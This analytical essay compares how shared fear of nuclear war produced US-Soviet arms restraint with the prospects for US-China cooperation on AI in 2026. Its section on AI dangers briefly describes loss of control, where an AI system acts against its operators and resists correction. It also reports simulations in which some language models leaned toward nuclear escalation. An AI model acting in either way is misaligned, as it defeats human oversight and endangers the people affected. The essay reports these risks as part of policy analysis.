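# Nuclear Danger in the Cold War and AI Risk: Why Shared Fear Is Harder to Build

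## What shared threat perception means

During the Cold War, from the late 1940s until about 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union both prepared for a nuclear war that both dreaded. They stayed enemies throughout, but after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 they set up a direct communications link between their capitals, and over the following decades they accepted limits on how they tested, built and deployed nuclear weapons. One common explanation is that they had come to fear the same event.

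In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI), which made it a practical question whether the technology could have a similar effect on the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November. The two leaders discussed the subject again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November.

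Political scientists use "threat perception" loosely, for anything from counting a neighbour's tanks to sensing its hostility. *Shared* threat perception is narrower. Rivals have it when both fear the same outcome, each knows the other fears it, and they roughly agree on what would cause it.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Two governments may both call a technology dangerous but fear different outcomes, such as military defeat for one and unrest at home for the other. A government that fears war but believes its rival would welcome one will keep arming. Two governments that fear the same war, and know that they both do, can still draw opposite conclusions if one thinks the danger comes from having too many missiles on alert and the other thinks it comes from looking weak.

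In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) explained why states may fail to act on a common interest even when they recognise it. No authority stands above states to enforce their bargains, so a policy that would benefit a state if the other side cooperated may bring disaster if it does not. The result is a "security dilemma", in which many of the steps that states take for their own safety make other states less safe, often without anyone intending it (Jervis, *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*). Jervis modelled the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when exploiting the other side gains little, when mutual non-cooperation does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

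Suppose two governments each choose between holding back and pressing ahead with a weapon. In this invented example, a government scores 5 if it alone presses ahead, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both press ahead and 0 if it alone holds back. Each government scores higher by pressing ahead, whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both press ahead and score 1, when both could have scored 3 by holding back.

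Now suppose both governments come to believe that even a lone winner would risk ruin, so that pressing ahead alone is worth only 2, while the other scores stay the same. Each now does better to hold back if its rival holds back, but still does better to press ahead if its rival presses ahead. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* and pressing ahead is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. Fear of the outcome changes a government's scores, and knowing that its rival shares the fear raises *p*. If only one government has changed its mind, the other still scores 5 by pressing ahead alone, and the frightened government, seeing this, presses ahead too. Agreement about causes is more basic, because without it the two governments cannot settle which acts count as holding back.

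### Three kinds of fear

"Fear of the bomb" and "fear of AI" each cover three different fears. The first is fear of what a rival state will do with its power. The second is fear of an event, such as nuclear war, that would ruin both sides and leave the winner about as badly off as the loser. The third is fear that the technology itself will do harm, whoever holds it and whatever they intend.

Leaders voiced all of these fears within two days in November 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Their statement expressed fear of an event that would ruin all three countries. At a press conference the next day, Trump expressed fear of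 the rival, or at least of coming second to it, when he said of AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence" or SI, "Whoever wins SI wins." He also said he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with Xi because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of the guardrails, and that on nuclear risks the three leaders had agreed only to keep talking. Such statements are easy to make, so although they are decent evidence of which fears leaders will admit to in public, they reveal little about which fears would change a policy.

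Countries can fear a rival without fearing a common disaster, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the first years of the nuclear age. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Other scholars in the review point to concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics as well. Each side distrusted the other, but a war that would destroy both countries was not yet possible, because the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949.

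Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this failure with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers had reached mutual vulnerability, meaning that each could destroy the other even if the other struck first. If this view is right, hostility and a frightening weapon were not enough to make the two governments bargain.

### Kinds of restraint

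Restraint is a state's decision not to build, test, deploy or use something it could. A state can decide this alone or by agreement with a rival, and agreements vary considerably in how much each side gives up.

Confidence-building measures are the least demanding option. They are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons, so strictly speaking they are a preliminary to restraint. War on the Rocks (2026), an online publication on security policy, traces the main Cold War examples. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, and Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to establish Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices for exchanging messages. The hotline was still in use in October 2016, when President Barack Obama warned Putin over it about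 interference in the American election. But governments can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces called for by the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

Rules of conduct go a little further because they restrict what commanders may do. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet captains gave up certain dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships. The agreement did not change the size of either fleet, and War on the Rocks counts it among the confidence-building measures.

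Numerical limits on weapons require a counting rule, which is an agreed way to convert observable objects such as missile launchers into a number, and a way to check that number. For much of the Cold War, each state checked it using national technical means, its own satellites and sensors that could observe the other's territory from outside. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

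A ban forbids an activity or a class of weapon altogether, as a 1963 treaty did for nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A ban is stricter than a cap, but it can be easier to police because a single sighting can prove a breach.

The AI agreements between the United States and China sit mostly at the weak end of this range. The September 2026 agreement set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks, neither comes with verification or enforcement, and neither would restrain AI development in either country. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

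One item would be restraint in the full sense if both sides kept to it. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This rule governs how AI is used, and compliance would be very hard to check from outside because satellite photographs can't show whether a person is in the chain of command.

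### The dangers and the actors

People who worry about AI worry about different things. Four categories cover most of what governments discuss.

*Misuse* means that a person, group or state uses AI to do deliberate harm, for instance to break into computer networks or to help design a weapon.

*Accident and loss of control* covers harm that nobody intended. In an accident, a system fails, while in loss of control, it acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 made loss of control a more concrete possibility.

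*Military escalation* means that AI in weapons, early-warning systems or advice to commanders helps to start or widen a war that neither side wants. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tended towards nuclear options in simulated crises. It also reports that in spring 2026, while the United States was fighting Iran, a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly set off a war between Washington and Beijing.

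*Dominance* means that one state gets so far ahead in AI that the others can no longer protect their interests against it.

Only some of these could support a shared fear. Fear of dominance is fear of the rival, and one capital may hope for what the other dreads. Fear of military escalation comes closest to the fear of the Cold War. Fear of losing control is most clearly a fear of the technology itself, and in its extreme form, loss of control would ruin both countries too. Xi's language in Shenzhen fits this fear. He called for coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

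It is harder to say whether the two governments see misuse as a shared threat. The Chinese account of the September meeting, quoted in War on the Rocks, referred to jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI". In November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and he called an American lead the best defence against them. Both governments object to misuse, but Bessent attributes part of the problem to Chinese models, and Beijing is unlikely to agree. War on the Rocks adds that China also judges AI risks by what they mean for the security of the ruling party, a concern with no American counterpart.

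The main actors are the American and Chinese governments and a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips most advanced models run on. Russia, the other great nuclear power, matters far less in AI; Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players.

In late 2026, offices and armies already use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models write and repair software, analyse documents and images, and carry out long tasks as "agents" that operate other programs. Armed forces have used AI tools in the conflicts in Ukraine and the Middle East. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, compares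 over $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

Trump ranks the United States first and China second. Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, and that the most advanced chip it could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. Both men have reason to talk up the American position, and Trump conceded that China makes its own chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to the computing power needed to train and run AI models, including capacity that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

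Official terms can mislead. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. The Trump administration uses the word for advanced AI in general, and the White House said Trump and Xi had both adopted it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings still use "AI".

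### Seven features of nuclear danger

At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, participants described the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons as certain and comparatively well understood, and the technology as one that states had developed and tightly controlled. They called the risks of AI uncertain and spread across civilian and military life, and its development overwhelmingly private. Critics of the nuclear comparison whom Hatz reviews make similar points. Taken apart, the contrast comes to seven features:

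1. Demonstrated destruction: after Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, nobody had to imagine what the weapon did.
2. The object of fear: one event, nuclear war, stood at the centre of it.
3. Agreement on the odds: how far experts and governments agree about the likelihood of catastrophe and the path to it.
4. Mutual vulnerability: neither superpower could expect to strike first and survive the reply.
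5. Countable arsenals: missiles, bombers and submarines are large objects that a rival can see and number.
6. State ownership: the governments that signed the agreements also owned the weapons.
7. Commercial value: a warhead earns nothing, so giving one up costs no company its business.

The first four features concern whether rivals come to share a fear, and the last three concern whether they can act on it without giving up more than they are willing to. The Cold War is a single case in which most of these features were present, so it is hard to tell which of them turned mutual fear into restraint and which merely accompanied it.

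## How fear of nuclear war led to restraint

Stated in full, the argument that fear of nuclear war produced restraint has five premises:

1. Leaders in Washington and Moscow believed that a nuclear war would ruin both countries.
2. Each side believed that the other believed this too.
3. Neither side could remove the danger alone, whether by striking first, building defences or piling up more weapons.
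4. The two sides had within reach a measure that was limited, that each could check, and that neither found too expensive.
5. Domestic politics let the leaders accept it.

In this argument, fear motivates leaders to seek an agreement, but they still need one they can sign. Almost all of the argument's premises were false in 1946, when countries made the first serious attempt at an agreement.

### The failure of 1946

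By 1946 governments knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. In January the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, whose mandate included eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals and devising safeguards against cheating. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, read out the mandate in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*.

The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led a panel of advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Reactors for electricity and factories for bombs need the same raw materials and much of the same equipment, so an inspector visiting a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. The panel therefore wanted an international monopoly, starting at the uranium and thorium mines. Anyone else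 running a dangerous plant would be in breach, whatever the purpose. Once these controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

President Harry Truman asked Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch made it stricter, demanding "condign punishments" for violators and insisting that no great power be able to veto them. Delegates received the speech warmly, but *Faces to the Sun*, a *Time* news report from that month, recorded private complaints that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

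Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal for an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, described it in a telegram to Washington. Washington wanted controls in place before it cut its stockpile, but Moscow wanted a ban before it negotiated about controls. Neither government changed its position in the next six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and on 31 December the Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on Baruch's proposal.

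The five premises help explain why. The United States had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so only Soviet cities were at risk. Stalin also thought he could deal with the danger alone by building his own bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he had put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The proposed measure was also far from limited. It would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners and ruled out a Soviet bomb, while the United States kept its own weapons until a later stage.

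A gentler plan might also have failed. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The failure of the 1946 talks is therefore good evidence that demonstrating the weapon does not produce restraint by itself. But so many other conditions for restraint were missing that it is hard to infer from this case which one mattered most.

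### Two governments, frightened separately

The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Such bombs can be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and they changed what leaders thought a war would mean. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2011) describes this change in both Soviet and American leaders in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when he became Soviet party leader and learned the facts about nuclear power, he could not sleep for several days. He slept again once he had convinced himself that nobody could use the weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower reached much the same view, saying of nuclear war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

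Nye calls this process learning, meaning that new knowledge gradually changes what a government sees as its interests. He argues that the two governments learned in parallel, each from its own tests and calculations, and that their beliefs converged well before they cooperated. They reached similar conclusions about false alarms and accidents, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and the expense of the arms race. Yet they did not negotiate directly over the size and make-up of their forces until the third decade of the nuclear age. It took until 1985 for an American president and a Soviet leader to jointly make the declaration against nuclear war that Trump, Xi and Putin repeated in Shenzhen.

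Khrushchev's story comes from his own recollections, and it flatters him. The ending, "But all the same we must be prepared," is less flattering and probably more informative. He kept building nuclear weapons even though fear had persuaded him that they were unusable.

Fear of nuclear war did not reach all officials at the same time. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, head of the US Strategic Air Command, told a civilian investigator that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. When the investigator objected that this was not national policy, LeMay answered that it was his policy. Three years later his old command drew up a war plan that would have dropped 2,164 megatons on the Soviet Union and China together. Soviet officers disagreed about whether a nuclear war could be won. *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) cites a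 1965 exchange in which General Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve politics, while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". The claim that "leaders believed war would ruin both sides" is therefore true of a few people at the top, whose large organisations were still planning to win.

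### The missile crisis and the agreements of 1963

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and over the next two weeks President John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev came closer to nuclear war than any leaders before or since. According to *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay by the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, American intelligence estimated that year that even if the United States launched a successful first strike, the Soviet reply might kill 62 million Americans. The United States had far more weapons, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later concluded that a few Soviet bombs had been enough to deter it.

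Each leader also learned something about the other during the crisis. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they were pulling on the ends of a knotted rope, and that if they kept pulling, the knot would become too tight for either of them to untie. The letter gave Kennedy a reason to think that Khrushchev also dreaded nuclear war. Khrushchev might have been bluffing, but he backed his words by withdrawing the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

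The two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain in August. The hotline fits the five premises almost perfectly. Messages between the capitals had taken hours during the crisis, and neither government could have fixed this alone because a communications link needs two ends. The link cost little and didn't require either side to give up any weapons.

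Fear of nuclear war explains the test ban less well. Atmospheric tests do not start wars, and Kissinger and Allison describe the ban's purpose as protecting citizens from radioactive fallout. Nye likewise thinks one could regard it as largely an environmental treaty. Talks on a ban had begun in 1958, and the nuclear powers had stopped testing for almost three years until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, so the idea cannot have come from the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis seems to have pushed two leaders to finish something they had already begun. Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University, which Nye regards as the basis for the final talks, came in June 1963, only months after the crisis.

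Khrushchev had other motives. His alliance with China was breaking up, and a test ban put Beijing in an awkward position because China was still a year away from its first nuclear test. Weil (2011), in *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev's foreign policy, compares learning with explanations based on relations with China, the balance of nuclear forces and Soviet domestic politics. All of these could have moved Khrushchev toward the test ban in 1963, so it is hard to say exactly how much fear contributed.

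Kennedy wanted to stop all tests, but the treaty left underground testing legal. A state could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, but it could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington therefore asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow would accept no more than three. The same leaders, with the same fears in the same year, banned the tests that each could detect from home but not the others. Verification was not the only obstacle, because weapons designers in both countries also wanted to continue testing. Kennedy had to promise his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme before the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

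### The experts behind the 1972 agreements

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's defences against long-range missiles to two sites. An interim agreement, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

Limiting defences is harder to understand than limiting launchers, because it means agreeing to remain vulnerable. The reasoning was that a country with good defences might be tempted to strike first and rely on them to stop whatever missiles the enemy had left. The enemy, foreseeing this, would build more missiles or fire them early in a crisis. Defences could therefore make war more likely even if the country that built them meant no harm.

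Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces this reasoning to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognised authority in their field who share an account of causes and want governments to adopt a particular policy. It included physicists who advised the White House and economists such as Thomas Schelling. Nobody had any experience of nuclear war. When a general challenged Alain Enthoven, a young Pentagon analyst, about war plans in the early 1960s, Enthoven replied, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Leaders therefore had to base their expectations on theory, which gave the experts who supplied it unusual influence.

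One of them, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, described how he changed his mind. In 1957 he directed the staff of the Gaither study, which the government had commissioned on how to protect the country from nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no amount of defence could prevent an enormous loss of life so long as the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts. Calculation had led him to the premise that neither side could remove the danger alone. Without such work, a government could easily have shared Khrushchev's horror and concluded that it needed stronger defences.

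According to Adler, the American government adopted the experts' ideas as its negotiating position, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. There is some evidence that Soviet thinking changed. In 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, Kosygin was baffled and annoyed at the suggestion that he should leave his people unprotected. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. Scientists from both blocs had been discussing such questions since 1957 at the unofficial Pugwash Conferences. The official talks also spread knowledge. As Nye relates, Soviet generals complained that the Americans kept discussing sensitive military information in front of the civilians on the Soviet delegation.

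But persuasion is hard to prove. The Soviet Union had a simpler reason to sign, since a full American missile defence would probably have worked better than its own. The American experts were also divided. Adler describes several factions that shared enough ground to resist common opponents. In 1946, while the strategist Bernard Brodie was writing that the chief purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars, William Borden published a book arguing that nuclear wars could be won. Officials chose between such views and might have chosen differently.

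Nye and Adler seem to disagree about whether each government learned separately or one taught the other. Both are probably right, but about different beliefs. Nobody had to teach Khrushchev that hydrogen bombs were terrible. The idea that missile defenses can be dangerous is much less obvious, and Soviet officials more plausibly learned it from Americans.

### Reagan's change of view

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 determined to rebuild American forces, and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a report on cooperation between rivals, notes that these included the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II.

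A popular explanation is that the events of autumn 1983 frightened Reagan. On 10 October he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In early November the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet forces went on alert, apparently because their commanders feared the exercise might conceal a real attack. On 18 November Reagan wrote that the Soviet leaders were so afraid of being attacked that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. In January 1984 he made an unusually conciliatory speech on television.

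Reagan's diary does not support the idea of a sudden conversion, and it is better evidence of his motives than a memoir because he wrote it before he knew how events would turn out. He had already proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in November 1981 and said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won. In his diary entry about *The Day After*, Reagan took the film as a reason to maintain a deterrent as well as to prevent war. The first new American missiles arrived in Europe on schedule in November 1983.

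Reagan had feared nuclear war for years, but his belief that Soviet leaders feared it too appears to date from 1983. He had assumed they knew the United States would never attack first, and he later wrote that he was surprised to learn many of them were genuinely afraid. How much Able Archer contributed to this change is uncertain. His diary entry of 18 November does not mention it, and American intelligence assessments have differed on how alarmed the Soviet leadership was. A 1984 estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent war, while a 1990 review for the White House treated the episode as much more serious.

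Voters were frightened as well. In a later essay, *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye recalls that the writer Jonathan Schell called abolishing nuclear weapons the only solution, partly because of the possibility of nuclear winter, and that American Catholic bishops warned of humanity's power to destroy God's creation. Public fear made it easier for a president to negotiate, though Reagan won a landslide in 1984 without having signed an arms control treaty.

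Reagan also lacked a partner until Gorbachev took office in March 1985. Khrushchev had often presented peaceful coexistence as a means of defeating capitalism, and Brezhnev had demanded equal security with the United States. Gorbachev held that security between the two countries could only be "mutual", according to *Arms Control*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com. He halted Soviet underground tests from 1985 to 1987 without waiting for Washington to do the same, and admitted American scientists with seismic equipment. He probably did more to bring about the INF Treaty than anything Reagan saw on television. The treaty followed the terms that Reagan had offered in 1981 and Moscow had rejected. The Soviet Union scrapped more than twice as many missiles as the United States and accepted inspectors on its territory.

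Reagan never gave up hope that the United States could remove the danger alone. In 1983 he launched a research programme for a shield that he said would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on huge cuts in their arsenals, but the meeting collapsed because Reagan would not confine work on the shield to the laboratory. The INF Treaty became possible after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on settling that dispute.

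### Other explanations

Fear alone cannot explain the timing of the agreements between the superpowers. Leaders in Washington and Moscow dreaded nuclear war from the mid-1950s onwards, and their fear did not vary much, yet they reached agreements in bursts separated by long gaps.

Cost may explain part of the restraint. Missile defences were very expensive, and in 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of stopping the American system. Soviet military spending was a heavy burden on a weak economy by the time Gorbachev took over. But saving money cannot explain the hotline, and the two arsenals kept growing after 1972, to a combined peak of more than 60,000 weapons.

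Parity, or rough equality of forces, explains some agreements better than others. The Soviet Union accepted a freeze on launchers only after it had as many as the United States, and it probably would not have agreed to permanent inferiority. But the two governments signed the test ban in 1963, when the United States was far ahead.

The superpowers also had allies to manage and a privileged position to protect. The theorist Hedley Bull observed at the time that the agreements served the superpowers' joint interest in preserving the existing distribution of power. This is clearest in the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, whose main burden fell on countries without them. Alliance politics also shaped the INF Treaty. European governments had asked for the American missiles as a reply to the SS-20, so Washington had to consider how secure those governments would feel if it traded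 the missiles away.

The most cynical account is that each side used agreements to shift the competition to areas where it was stronger. The historian John Maurer has argued that arms control is not always cooperative, and SALT I is a good example. The Soviet Union was building launchers quickly in 1972 and the United States was not, so a freeze suited Washington. The United States led in fitting several warheads to one missile, which SALT I did not restrict because it counted launchers rather than warheads. The ABM Treaty is harder to explain this way, since it restricted a technology in which the Americans were probably ahead, but Nixon may have thought Congress was about to block it anyway.

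These explanations account well for what the agreements contained and when the two sides signed them, but less well for why bitter enemies thought it worth negotiating at all. Fear also contributed to the arms race as well as to restraint. Nye describes a "usability paradox": weapons that nobody could use would not deter anyone, so each side drew up plans to make its weapons look usable. Once missiles could cross the world in half an hour, strategists also worried that a surprise attack might destroy a small arsenal, and they asked for a larger one. In 1976 the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of prominent Americans, warned of American weakness when the country had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

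### Which conditions mattered

The table sets the five premises against seven proposals. Some entries are judgement calls, and a historian could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Proposal | Both feared ruin | Each knew the other did | Neither could escape alone | Limited and checkable | Domestic support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control, 1946 | No | No | No | No | Untested | Failed |
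| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty |
| Ban on all tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | Failed |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreements |
| SALT II, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Signed, never ratified |
| Deep cuts at Reykjavik, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Doubtful | Doubtful | Failed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Treaty |

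The two governments never agreed to limit their nuclear weapons without both a fear of shared ruin and a limited measure they could check, so both conditions look necessary. The evidence is stronger for checking because of the two test bans of 1963. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons also supports the need for checking. Both superpowers joined it, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme. Governments may sign agreements they cannot check, but it is unwise to rely on those agreements for restraint.

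Domestic support helped but may not have been essential. The Senate never approved SALT II, which would have capped long-range missiles and bombers, but both sides largely kept to its limits until 1986. The INF Treaty suggests that even a leader who hopes to escape the danger alone can accept a limit, provided he can still pursue that escape. A crisis helped produce the 1963 agreement and experts helped produce the 1972 one, but neither agreement depended on both. In every case after 1946, each side knew the other was afraid, so we cannot tell from the table what would have happened without that knowledge. Reagan's diary is still the best evidence that it mattered.

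Each of the five conditions can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, and the Cold War produced only a few of them. The cases also were not independent, because they involved the same two countries and, as Nye points out, early steps in cooperation encouraged later ones. The INF negotiators had 25 years of habits and precedents that Kennedy and Khrushchev lacked. Another pair of rivals might have needed more or less than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

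## Demonstrated nuclear destruction and largely unseen AI harm

On the night of 9 March 1945, more than 300 American aircraft firebombed Tokyo and killed over 100,000 people. Five months later, one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws this comparison in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists. People already knew that air raids could burn down a city, but Hiroshima, and Nagasaki three days later, showed that a single bomb could now destroy one.

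Because the bombing of Hiroshima was public, it could create shared fear as well as individual fear. President Truman announced it the same day, so Stalin knew what the bomb could do, and Truman knew that Stalin knew. It was also clear that the bomb had caused the destruction, rather than bad luck or poor firefighting.

Anyone who knew some physics could also extrapolate from Hiroshima. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's power. The Hiroshima bomb, equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT, wrecked most buildings within about a mile. A bomb a thousand times as powerful would do the same within about ten miles, across an area about a hundred times as large. Officials who had never seen a hydrogen bomb used could work out what it would do to Moscow or New York. The Baruch Plan still failed, but because everyone agreed that the weapon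 worked, later disputes were about how to live with it.

### Castle Bravo

The public learned about the hydrogen bomb more slowly. After the first American test in November 1952, Truman ordered that no one make further statements about it without his approval, according to a letter from the Atomic Energy Commission (1952). On 7 January 1953 he told Congress that nuclear war was "not a possible policy for rational men", a line that the Federation of American Scientists (1953) reprinted in its newsletter. Few of his listeners could check this. The Eisenhower administration then tried to keep the words "hydrogen" and "thermonuclear" out of public discussion.

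The secrecy ended by accident on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a device code-named Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Because blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, the blast reached only about a third farther than planned. The fallout was a greater surprise. The device stood on a coral reef islet, and the explosion threw up huge amounts of radioactive debris. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb more than three times as powerful that produced far less fallout, because its fireball never touched the ground.

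About five hours after the explosion, powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that many of the inhabitants thought it was snow, and that they played in it and ate it. American forces did not evacuate them for two days. The powder also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was 14 miles outside the US Navy's declared danger area. When its 23 contaminated crewmen reached port on 14 March, the US government lost control of what the public knew about the explosion.

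American officials blamed a change in the wind, and the embassy in Tokyo asked the Japanese government whether any of the fishermen had communist connections. But American officials could not control the evidence. Japan had no atomic secrecy rules, so details of the fallout's composition became public there, and scientists found traces of radioactive material in Australia, India and Europe. One of the crew died that September. In an otherwise misleading press conference, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, admitted that a hydrogen bomb could be "large enough to take out a city".

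Castle Bravo is a good example of what people who worry about AI call a warning shot, a harmful but limited event that shows a larger danger is real. It did not persuade governments quickly. Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on testing, but the American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within two months. They argued that the United States was ahead in nuclear technology and that Moscow could use a pause to catch up, then break the agreement. The test ban took another nine years. The restraint that Castle Bravo helped produce addressed fallout, the harm people had seen, but did little about the larger danger of war.

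### Doubts about the first Soviet bomb

Good physical evidence does not always convince people. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that American forecasts after the war of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb ranged from two years to never. By 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. Burr (2009), drawing on declassified files, notes that this was the American detection system's 112th alert, and that earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), a memorandum of 9 September, compared the samples with those from American tests the year before, but still listed several possible causes,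 including an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, and gases from the United States' own plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington.

Over the next two weeks, American and British scientists analysed more air samples, and the US Navy analysed rainwater. They concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. On 20 September, when the scientists had almost finished, a paper from a separate CIA office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

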